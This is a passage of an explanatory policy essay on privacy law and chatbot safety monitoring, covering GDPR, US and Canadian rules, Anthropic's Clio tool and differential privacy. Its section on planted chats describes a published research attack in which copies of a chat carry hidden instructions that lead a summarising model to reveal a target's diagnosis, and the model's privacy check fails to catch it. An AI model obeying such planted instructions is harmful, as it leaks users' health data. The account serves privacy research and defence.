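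Both denials may well be true, but some scientists have stopped relying on them. Mestre is giving up Claude altogether, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). 张 describes a geneticist in Münster, Sandra Laurentino, who now uses AI only to check code for errors and first replaces variable names with generic labels that reveal nothing about the experiment.

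## What does the law allow, require and forbid?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre can't check for himself what Anthropic says about his chats. But because he works in Copenhagen, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles him to a copy of the personal data the company holds about him, which should include any scores. He can also complain to a regulator that has the power to inspect the company's systems. A biologist in much of the United States would have few rights beyond those in the provider's own terms.

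Neither place has a single law on safety monitoring. The rules come from data protection statutes, wiretapping law, criminal procedure and new child-safety acts, which were not all written to solve the same problem.

### May a provider monitor its users at all?

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. For safety monitoring, the most likely basis is *legitimate interests*, which has a three-part test. The provider must have a genuine and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the user's interests and rights, which get extra weight if the user is a child, must not outweigh it.

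Preventing people from planning violence with a chatbot is a legitimate interest, and it is hard to find threats without analysing messages. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the third part of the test. Software that scores the office worker's sentence about Daniel and discards a low score hardly affects the worker. A provider that kept the score for seven years would need a much better reason. Users can also object, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

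The GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects. In 2022 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that these rules also cover data that reveals such information indirectly. In that case, a spouse's name on an official's public declaration could reveal the official's sexual orientation. A suicide-risk score is therefore almost certainly health data.

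In the EU, a company can't process health data on the basis of legitimate interests alone. It also needs one of a short list of exceptions, and none fits a self-harm classifier well. Explicit consent would work, but a general "I agree" at sign-up probably isn't explicit enough. The exception for saving lives applies only when someone is physically or legally unable to consent, which isn't true of most adults who write about suicide. The exception for substantial public interest requires a specific law. A provider that looks for suicidal users may therefore have a weaker legal justification than one that looks for fraudsters.

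The UK has a law of the kind the EU exception requires. Its Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process health data without consent to protect children and adults at risk, if they cannot reasonably get consent or asking for it would undermine the protection. A 2025 act removes the balancing part of the legitimate-interests test for safeguarding, emergencies and crime prevention.

The GDPR also limits decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A provider may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the user explicitly consents. In general, the user can then ask for a human review and contest the result. Hiding gory stories from an adult probably isn't significant enough, but closing an account that someone needs for work might be.

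This rule can still apply when a human reviews the decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a provider could not avoid the rule by having a reviewer approve every ban the classifier suggests.

The US has no general federal privacy statute, and federal law leaves most questions about monitoring AI users to the provider's terms. Wiretapping law allows people to record conversations they take part in, and a provider can argue that it takes part in every chat with its own chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their users, so a provider could face action if it read chats after promising never to do so. The risk is much lower if its terms reserve a broad right to monitor. Many states have privacy acts that let people see and delete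 their data, but these usually leave companies free to detect illegal activity.

### What did the Canadian regulators decide about OpenAI?

Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, is based on consent and also requires a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. In May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a joint investigation of OpenAI. The investigation mainly covered how the company collected and used personal information to develop GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it has since retired.

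According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), Canadian privacy regulators found OpenAI had collected too much personal information from the internet. They accepted that training on users' chats served an appropriate purpose. But the federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices found that OpenAI should have obtained users' express consent, because chats could contain sensitive information and many users didn't know that human trainers might read them. Quebec's regulator found that training on chats should have been off by default.

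The four offices disagreed about whether OpenAI had fixed the problems. The federal commissioner found the complaint well founded but conditionally resolved, because of OpenAI's new safeguards and promises. British Columbia and Alberta, whose statutes are more specific, found that OpenAI still lacked, and could not obtain, consent for the data it had scraped. Quebec left its findings on consent and retention unresolved.

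None of this settles whether OpenAI may scan chats for threats or when it should call the police. At the news conference, the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said Tumbler Ridge raised "a separate issue" about companies' duty to disclose risks to the authorities, and that Parliament might consider it (Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*).

The reasoning still has some bearing on safety monitoring. If chats are sensitive enough to need express consent for training, a suicide-risk score is at least as sensitive. The regulators also found that OpenAI's export tool did not always give users all the personal information the company held about them. They did not mention safety scores, but a user who wants to see one would face the same obstacle. A provider could answer that preventing deaths is a stronger reason than improving a model, and PIPEDA allows companies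 to use information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. That exception covers responding to a particular message more easily than routinely scanning everyone's messages.

### May a provider reuse what it collected for safety?

Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, a company must collect data for specific, stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the company must consider at least five factors.

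Suppose a woman in Lyon tells a chatbot that she can't see the point of going on. A classifier flags the message as a self-harm risk, and the chatbot gives her a helpline number. Two months later, the provider's advertising team wants to use the flag to show her advertisements for a paid therapy app. Another team suggests using it to hide gambling advertisements from her.

| Factor | Choosing therapy advertisements | Hiding gambling advertisements |
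|---|---|---|
| Link to the original purpose | Weak, because the new aim is to sell | Fairly close, because both uses aim to prevent harm |
| Context in which she shared the data | She was confiding in a chatbot and did not expect an advertiser to benefit | The same, but she would probably be less surprised |
| Kind of data | Health | Health |
| Consequences for her | A company profits from her distress, and someone beside her may see the advertisement | She misses some advertisements |
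| Safeguards | Advertisers could receive only totals, but her own screen would still reflect the flag | The flag could expire quickly and be visible only to the filter |

The first use fails almost every criterion, so the provider would need her consent, which would have to be explicit because the flag is health data. If the service counts as an online platform under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the provider may not use health data to target her even if she agrees. The second use is probably compatible, but it still needs one of the exceptions for health data.

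In the United States, the result would depend more on what the provider had promised. In 2023, the FTC took action against the online counselling company BetterHelp for sharing users' mental health information with advertising platforms after promising to keep it private. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million and stop sharing health data for advertising. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, and requires consent for uses beyond providing the service the person asked for.

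Canada may also regulate inferences explicitly. Bill C-36, which the government tabled on 15 June 2026 to replace the privacy part of PIPEDA, would count information inferred about a person as personal information, according to the law firm Smart & Biggar. The bill would require express consent by default but add new exceptions. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that one is for legitimate interests. Providers might therefore argue for safety monitoring in Canada much as they do in Europe.

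### May it tell the police?

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing their contents. One exception lets a company disclose them to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay". Until 2002 the danger also had to be immediate. A company may therefore report a serious plan before the day of the attack, but disclosing a vague threat about next year would be hard to justify under this exception.

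Under the act, only American bodies count as government bodies, which may be why OpenAI's information about the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI. The emergency exception doesn't cover telling the intended victim what the user wrote. A provider could instead rely on the user's consent, since its terms mention referrals. Few users would realise they had agreed to that, though. It is unclear how well a law about carrying and storing messages applies to a conversation with the provider's own software. If the act doesn't apply, federal law restricts the provider even less.

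EU law treats individual reports differently from systematic collection. A recital in the GDPR treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case as a legitimate interest. But in a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a private company can't, in principle, rely on legitimate interests to process data in order to share it with the police, because fighting crime is unrelated to its commercial activity. The company may do so if a law requires it to. A provider that finds a murder plan while enforcing its own rules can therefore probably report it safely, but a provider that scanned chats mainly to supply the police would need a statute requiring it to do so.

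Canada's PIPEDA has two relevant exceptions to its consent requirement. A company may disclose information on its own initiative to a government institution if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that has happened or is about to. It may also disclose information to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but it must then inform the person the information is about in writing without delay. Such a right to learn about a referral is rare, and a company can avoid giving notice by reporting the threat as a crime.

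### Must it tell them?

When providers know about child sexual abuse material, US law requires them to report it to the CyberTipline and preserve the report's contents for a year. Since 2024, they have also had to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. The law doesn't require them to search for any of it.

The broadest existing duty to report threats of violence is probably in the EU's DSA, which predates the Tumbler Ridge attack. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. Hosting means storing information that users provide, at their request. A service that saves people's chats arguably does that, but a provider could reply that its main business is generating answers. If the duty applies, OpenAI's rule that a threat must be both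 credible and imminent may be too narrow in the EU, since the DSA does not mention imminence.

Canada considered a similar duty after Tumbler Ridge. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, warned within two weeks of the attack that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable" (The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026)). The Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, does not require AI companies to report violent content to the police. British Columbia had asked for such a requirement, and its attorney general said the bill fell short (Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

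Instead, the bill would make providers publish their rules. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) explains that each chatbot operator would have to submit a public safety plan. The plan would include the operator's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police about a risk of death or serious injury, and statistics on its notifications. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. But plans from companies that do report users, such as OpenAI, would give users the written criteria they currently lack. The statistics would be more useful if the regulations also required companies to count mistaken reports.

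The Epoch Times commentary *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and large penalties would push companies to monitor more chats and disclose more of them to the police. The claim about monitoring is persuasive, because penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The claim about disclosure is weaker, since the bill would not penalise a company for failing to make a report. The civil lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge give companies a more direct reason to report users.

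| Rule | What triggers it | What the provider may or must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US child-protection law | Knowledge of apparent abuse material | Must report | In force |
| US Stored Communications Act | Emergency with danger of death or serious injury | May tell a US government body | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Must report, if it is a hosting service | In force |
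| Canada's PIPEDA | A crime, or an emergency threatening life, health or security | May disclose without consent | In force; Bill C-36 would replace it |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Risk of death or serious injury | Must publish any criteria for telling police, with statistics | In committee |

In early December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on Bill C-34, and it will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister says he is open to them. Even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, its provisions could take years to come fully into force because so much depends on regulations not yet written, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

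### When does a company's search become the government's?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. If a provider reads a user's chats on its own initiative and finds evidence of a crime, it can give them to the police, who don't need a warrant to look at what the company has already examined. The Supreme Court established this rule in 1984 in *United States v. Jacobsen*, in which employees of a delivery company had opened a damaged package and found drugs.

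Courts disagree about how to apply this to software. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system matched four email attachments to known abuse images, but no Google employee opened them. A federal appeals court in California held that an investigator needed a warrant to look at them. Two other appeals courts had reached the opposite conclusion in similar cases. In 2016, another court held that the centre that runs the CyberTipline had itself conducted a government search when it opened an email and attachments the provider had not examined.

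Human review therefore also affects whether police need a warrant. If OpenAI's reviewer has read a conversation, the police can probably read it without one. If only a classifier has scored it, some courts may require a warrant. In either case, police would need a warrant for the user's other chats unless another exception applies.

A company's search can also count as a government search if the government requires or strongly encourages it. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways, including tests that federal rules allowed but did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged them. This gives Congress a reason not to make providers search for abuse material, because defendants could then argue that every scan was a government search without a warrant, and courts might exclude the evidence.

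The same problem could arise with laws about violent threats. The risk is greater if a law requires detection and also provides for reports to the authorities. A law that requires a chatbot to recognise suicidal users and show them a helpline is unlikely to cause the problem, because its purpose is to help the user and the police receive nothing.

In Canada, section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people's reasonable expectation of privacy against the state. A law that authorises a search must intrude "no more than reasonably necessary", according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2014 that police needed legal authority to obtain a subscriber's identity from an internet company, even though privacy law let companies disclose some information voluntarily. Police who ask a provider for more information after a referral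 would probably need a warrant, except in an emergency.

### Must a provider find out ages?

The DSA requires online platforms that children can use to give children a high level of privacy and safety. This duty does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a child. The European Commission nevertheless recommends age verification for the riskiest services, such as pornography. These duties cover platforms that spread users' content to the public, so they don't clearly apply to a private conversation with a chatbot.

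The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. It covers pornography, search services and services where users share content with each other, so a chatbot that only talks with users one-on-one may fall outside it. The government announced in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the act's rules on illegal content. Services that the act covers must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from pornography and from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, lists methods such as photo ID and facial age estimation. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include guessing age from someone's chats.

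California has gone furthest towards requiring providers to know users' ages. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. As Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Protecting everyone requires no profiling, but a company with many paying adults will probably prefer to determine users' ages.

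Another California law could make the sorting less intrusive. From 2027, the Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and to send apps only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. The age is self-declared, so a child can lie. If a developer has clear and convincing information that the bracket is wrong, it must rely on that information instead. A chatbot developer could hardly ignore a user who repeatedly writes that they are 13, but the rule doesn't seem to require developers to look for such evidence.

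Bill C-34 would set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on designated social media services, but not on chatbots. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to confirm that most adults are old enough by checking their search and posting history, and to ask people who seem close to 16 for photo ID or a face scan. The bill would thus encourage platforms to infer the age of all their adult users, although it doesn't mention age inference. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) notes that the bill expressly allows companies to collect personal information to check age. DLA Piper adds that they must destroy verification data afterwards, but a platform could still keep the posting history it used for the estimate, because it already holds that history for other purposes.

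### Must it detect distress?

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists New York, California and Hawaii as the states where they are already in force. The other nine take effect in 2027. The laws require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, usually referral to a crisis line. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this to people who may harm others, and Georgia and Washington include eating disorders (MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026)).

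These laws don't require anyone to call the police. They also usually exempt products whose main purpose isn't companionship, such as customer service and business tools, so it isn't always clear whether they cover a general chatbot. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have pushed for wording that would exempt some of their key products.

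A California bill considered in 2026, the PAUSE Act, would have gone further by requiring companion chatbots to detect statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The chatbot would have first warned the user, and the operator would have needed a policy on pausing the chat, suspending the account and notifying "appropriate contacts or authorities" (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Laws that combine compulsory detection with reports to the authorities are the most likely to raise the private-search problem.

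Canada's Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. The office worker who wrote "I could kill Daniel" might be sent to a crisis counsellor instead of getting help with the message to HR. The threat of a large fine gives providers good reason to interrupt in doubtful cases.

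Osler notes that the bill doesn't require operators to search proactively for harmful content. But a provider can't interrupt a dangerous conversation unless software checks every message for danger, so in practice the bill would require constant scanning. The provider could scan messages as they arrive and wouldn't need to keep the resulting scores.

### Where safety and privacy duties conflict

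A provider that runs the same self-harm classifier everywhere may comply with the law in California but break it in France. California law requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users, while the GDPR treats the classifier's score as health data and offers no exception that clearly fits. Asking each user for explicit consent would solve the legal problem, but users who refused would lose the protection. An EU law like the UK's safeguarding rule would be better, especially if it also limited how long providers could keep the scores.

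Age checks create a different conflict, because learning a user's age can give a company new duties. Under US law, a company that knows a user is under 13 needs a parent's consent to collect the child's data, so some companies have had a reason not to find out. In February 2026, the FTC said it would not enforce this rule against companies that collect data only to check ages, provided that they meet conditions such as deleting it promptly. This gives companies one less reason to avoid checking, but it makes privacy protection depend on their keeping age data separate from their other data.

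Retention rules are harder to reconcile with the risk of lawsuits. The GDPR requires a company to delete personal data it no longer needs, but a provider sued over a missed threat will want its old flags to show that it acted reasonably, and may decide that it always needs them. Regulators could settle this by setting fixed retention periods for different kinds of flag, with a shorter one for flags that a reviewer has rejected.

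Most new chatbot bills in the United States concentrate on safety. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* finds privacy provisions less common at both state and federal level. One exception is the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model text that the Consumer Federation of America published and dozens of civil society groups endorsed. It addresses the use of inferences for advertising, users' access to their own chat logs and the government's access to them. It also covers classifying a user's personality or behaviour when the user hasn't asked for it. A legislature that adopted the provision on classification without an exception for safety could outlaw the scores for threats and self-harm that its other laws depend on.

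In Canada, one regulator may have to resolve such conflicts. Bill C-36 would create a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission to enforce the new privacy law, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-36* (2026). Gowling WLG says the commission would take over private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner. A regulator responsible for both safety and privacy could give providers one answer about what to scan and when to delete it. But after another attack like Tumbler Ridge, it would be under great pressure to favour safety, and no separate privacy commissioner could overrule it.

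## Can monitoring expose less and still work?

A regulator deciding what a provider may scan would want to know whether the provider could get the same result with less data. That depends on the purpose of the scanning. A provider can measure how often its violence classifier wrongly flags crime novelists without knowing their names, but to stop someone planning an attack, it has to find out who that person is.

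### How Clio works

The best-documented attempt to learn from chats without reading them is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation in a sample and extracts attributes, such as the language and what the user wants. It has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each description into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close together.
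3. The software drops any group that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.
6. Analysts see the groups that are left, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

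The system might summarize the office worker's message about Daniel as "wants help writing to HR about a conflict at work". It would group that summary with many similar requests, and an analyst would see a group about workplace complaints. A run on 100,000 conversations cost Anthropic about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues used Claude to write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers think the score was lower partly because Claude tends to avoid writing about such topics, but these are the topics a safety team cares about most.

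Clio's privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. A model rated how easily each text could identify someone, and about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary and to zero in the final group summaries. The rating model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. This is good evidence that Clio rarely leaks private details by accident, but the test did not include deliberate attempts to make it leak.

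### Research and enforcement

Anthropic also uses Clio to catch people who break its rules. For that work, it turns off two of the safeguards, the removal of small groups and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts.

In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and banned them. Anthropic doesn't use Clio's groupings to ban anyone automatically.

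The privacy claim is much stronger for research than for enforcement. A researcher never needs to know who the users are, so all the safeguards can stay on, and the test on 5,000 conversations applies. In enforcement, the user's protection depends mainly on Anthropic controlling which employees see the results. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says employees get no access to raw conversations and describes Clio as "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior". That description fits the research use, but not an investigation that ends with staff reading a suspect's chats.

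Some safety work doesn't require knowing which accounts chats came from. Tamkin and colleagues compared two models' judgements across groups of chats and found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic could look for errors like these with every privacy safeguard on.

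Clio detects patterns across many conversations, so it could not find a lone attacker. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a single case of extreme misuse.

### Opening the tool to outsiders

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them, and the researchers received only descriptions and counts of groups.

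This privacy made mistakes harder to find. If a badly worded question put conversations in the wrong group, nobody could read them to check. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users.

Such mistakes matter for safety too. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem even in ordinary chats if a question requires it to name one in every conversation. The descriptions also tend to overstate safety issues, partly because the instructions favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. When a study turns up apparent rule-breaking, Anthropic passes the group data to its enforcement team. The team receives no names, but a badly phrased question could lead it to start an investigation.

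Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results before publication. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, and could not identify any user. They linked one group to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. The audit covered the data intended for publication, and Anthropic's threat model (its list of the attacks it guards against) excludes its own internal use of the tool.

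### An attack with planted chats

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Suppose an attacker knows that a 28-year-old woman has a persistent cough and wants to learn her diagnosis. The attacker writes a chat with the same age, sex and symptom so that Clio will group it with hers, and adds hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the diagnosis. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker sends 49 copies, and her chat brings the group to 50.

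The researchers tried this on 100 invented medical chats, each mixed with 1,000 chats from WildChat. When Clio ran on Claude models, their best version named the right disease for 39% of the targets. A model guessing from age, sex and one symptom was right for 22%. A more cautious version answered for 17% of the targets and was always right. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the cautious version answered for 65% and was almost always right.

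In a further test, the attack extracted diseases from 163 group summaries, and the model running Clio's final check rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy rating, often on the grounds that an age, a sex and a common illness were too general to identify anyone.

Larger samples are safer. With 100,000 chats, the cautious attack on Claude models worked for only about 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers planting chats possible but impractical, because the company reveals a study's dates only afterwards and samples at random from a very large number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or people they know may now learn a study's design in advance, and that criminals already send Claude huge numbers of automated messages.

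Anthropic seems right that an ordinary user is at little risk from this attack, because the target's own chat must be in the sample and an attacker can't arrange that by planting more copies. The attack does more to undermine the idea that several imperfect checks are reliable together. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, also worked on a rival system, so he has an interest in the comparison, but that doesn't explain why the check failed.

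### A mathematical guarantee

The rival system, Urania, uses *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, M the analysis, and S any set of possible results. The analysis is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. If δ is zero, adding one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.04 when ε is 0.04, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 72 billion when ε is 25. The last limit guarantees almost no privacy.

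*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the grouping of conversations and to the size of each group. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and software adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most common keywords, so an attacker's hidden instructions never reach it.

The noise that hides individual people also hides topics. Urania covered 72% of the topics found by a version without the guarantee at the loosest setting, but only 8% at the strictest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even so, a model acting as judge usually preferred Urania's summaries, perhaps because the keywords kept them focused.

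The same amount of noise distorts results less in a larger group, so more data helps. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images. They kept the total privacy budget to 0.04 and still described about 800 groups. This is strong evidence that a large provider can study common uses under a strict privacy guarantee.

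A newer Google method produces an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real chats. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that on WildChat, the method's answers to factual questions were an average of 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the best earlier method. Analysts have to choose their questions in advance, so the method is less suited to discovering unexpected kinds of misuse.

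Differential privacy also made the planted-chat attack less effective. Even at ε = 25, the cautious attack was right only 48% of the time with Claude models, down from 100%. But Urania protects one conversation at a time, so someone who discusses the same illness in fifty chats gets weaker protection. It also doesn't protect the original chats, which the provider still holds.

Differential privacy cannot replace enforcement. It guarantees that the result of an analysis would look almost the same if any one conversation were missing, but a system for finding a would-be attacker has to react strongly to a single conversation.

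### Designs that keep text away from the provider

A provider could put its classifier on the user's phone, so that the phone checks each message and reports only the dangerous ones. This helps less if the chatbot runs on the provider's servers, because the message has to go there anyway to get an answer. A user could also tamper with the software, or study it to learn which wording it fails to detect.

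Sealed hardware deals with the first of these problems. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot normally read. The user's device checks that the environment is running the approved software, then sends it an encrypted message. The chatbot answers inside the environment, and the company's staff see neither the message nor the answer. Christakis gives the example of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has handled some of Apple's AI requests this way since 2024 and doesn't store them afterwards.

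A classifier can run inside the sealed environment too. If the 16-year-old girl in the earlier example wrote about suicide there, the software could show her a helpline without anyone else learning of it. But nobody could review her message or alert an adult.

Other designs leave the text with the provider but limit who can use it, or for how long.

| Design | Information flow it removes | Safety function it weakens |
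|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the user's device | Harmless messages to the provider's monitoring system | Comparing accounts; resisting tampering |
| Classifier in sealed hardware | Messages to staff and to other company systems | Human review, investigations and referrals |
| Flag stored without text | Old messages to reviewers, courts, police and thieves | Checking whether the flag was right |
| Short retention | Any use after the deletion date | Finding slow campaigns; rechecking old cases |
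| Separate storage and access for safety data | Scores and flagged chats to advertising and product teams | Very little, though investigators may work more slowly |
| Logged human access | Casual or improper reading by staff, if someone checks the log | Almost none |
| Notice after review | None; it adds a flow, from the provider to the user | Keeping an investigation secret |

Storing less can hurt the user. If the provider kept only the worker's threat score, nobody could see that the worker used the rest of the message to ask for help with HR. Anthropic's schedule can lead to this because it lets the company keep a score after deleting the flagged text. It would be fairer to delete the two together, or to keep only totals once the text is deleted.

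Short retention does more harm to safety, because the provider can't recheck old cases when it changes its rules. The provider could avoid most of that harm by keeping records of confirmed bans for violence longer than records of ordinary flags.

Separate storage offers the best trade-off between privacy and safety in the table. An advertising team has no safety reason to see a self-harm score, so denying the team access hardly affects investigators. Logging access also has little downside, and Anthropic already does this when reviewers open stored business conversations.

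Christakis recommends telling users when a conversation goes to a reviewer, or at least giving them a record of the kinds of access. A provider could delay the notice during an investigation. If the reviewer rejects the flag, the provider usually has no reason to wait before telling the user that someone read the chat.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis combines several of these protections in a proposal called *Sealed Mode*, a chatbot option for sensitive conversations that would be clearly labelled, perhaps as "Health & Wellbeing – Sealed Mode". The provider would not train on these chats or use them for advertising, would keep any personalisation within the mode, and would delete the chats on a strict schedule. Staff could read them only under narrow safety exceptions that outsiders could audit. Encryption and sealed hardware would enforce as much of this as possible, so users would depend less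 on the company's promises.

Health is Christakis's main example, but the idea could extend to legal advice and to conversations close to a crisis. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced a similar design, Incognito Chat, which lets WhatsApp users talk to Meta's chatbot inside a trusted execution environment. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) regard it as the first mass-market product with the Sealed Mode architecture and compare it to WhatsApp's encryption, which prevents Meta from reading messages between two users.

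The obvious objection is that dangerous users would choose the sealed option. A fraudster who knows that ordinary chats can get him banned has a strong reason to switch, and someone planning an attack could do the same. Defenders have several possible replies.

In a sealed chatbot, the model and a classifier inside the environment can still refuse to give instructions for making a weapon, without reporting the person who asked. This prevents some harm, but it wouldn't have helped the woman in Florida whose former boyfriend told ChatGPT that he would kill her. He needed no instructions, and she was in danger until somebody reported him.

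The provider could also restrict what the mode can do. A health mode doesn't need to write software, run automated tasks or answer thousands of messages an hour. Without those features, it would be of little use to hackers and spam networks. The provider would still have to link accounts through payments and connection data, since it couldn't compare their messages.

The sealed classifier could have a narrow exception for threats to life, releasing a conversation to a reviewer only if, for example, the user had named a victim and described a workable plan. The company could then still report some threats, but planned attacks are so rare that even with a good classifier, most of the conversations released would be harmless unless the threshold were very high. The company could also widen the exception later, so users would need to know its exact terms and how often it was used.

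Defenders can also point out that people who want no monitoring can already run a freely available model on their own computer. That argument is strong for skilled criminals but weaker for impulsive people, who often use whatever tool is most convenient. The man in Florida and the Tumbler Ridge attacker both used ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Some people like them would probably never switch to a sealed mode, but someone who treats a chatbot as a therapist for violent thoughts might well choose one labelled "wellbeing".

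The objection is therefore strong against sealing every conversation, but weaker against a limited mode for health. OpenAI already offers suicidal adults help without calling the police, and a sealed chatbot could do much the same. The main loss would be some warnings of violence against other people, and nobody has published figures on how many.

### What would an auditor need to see?

Christakis describes several ways to oversee a sealed mode, from companies' own declarations to technical standards and official certification. He doesn't choose between them, but insists that an independent party must be able to check the companies' claims. Such checks can be narrow. The Imperial College audit tested whether outsiders could identify users from the published results, but not what staff can open or when the company deletes a chat.

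To check those promises, an auditor would need the software and proof that the provider's servers run that version. They would also need a complete map of where each message, flag and score goes, including backups and contractors. With sealed hardware, they would have to examine every route data can take out, because an exception for emergencies or for fixing faults could release the same text as a deliberate leak.

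Access logs are useful only if staff can't edit them and the auditor can match each entry to a case that justified it. For Clio, the auditor should see every enforcement search, including what staff looked for, how many accounts they traced and how many of those people had done nothing wrong. Searches that found no wrongdoing matter most because they expose people whom the company has no reason to mention in public.

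An auditor checking differential privacy needs a list of every analysis that used the same conversations, because their privacy budgets add up. A hundred analyses with a budget of 0.04 each could total 4, which allows one conversation to multiply the probability of a result by up to about 55.

The auditor could test deletion and separation by planting artificial chats with distinctive phrases, some meant to trigger a flag and others not. The auditor would search the provider's systems for the phrases after the deletion date, and check whether any had reached the training data or the advertising system. The auditor would have to repeat these tests without warning, because a company can change its software after an audit.

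## When does a safety aim justify profiling?

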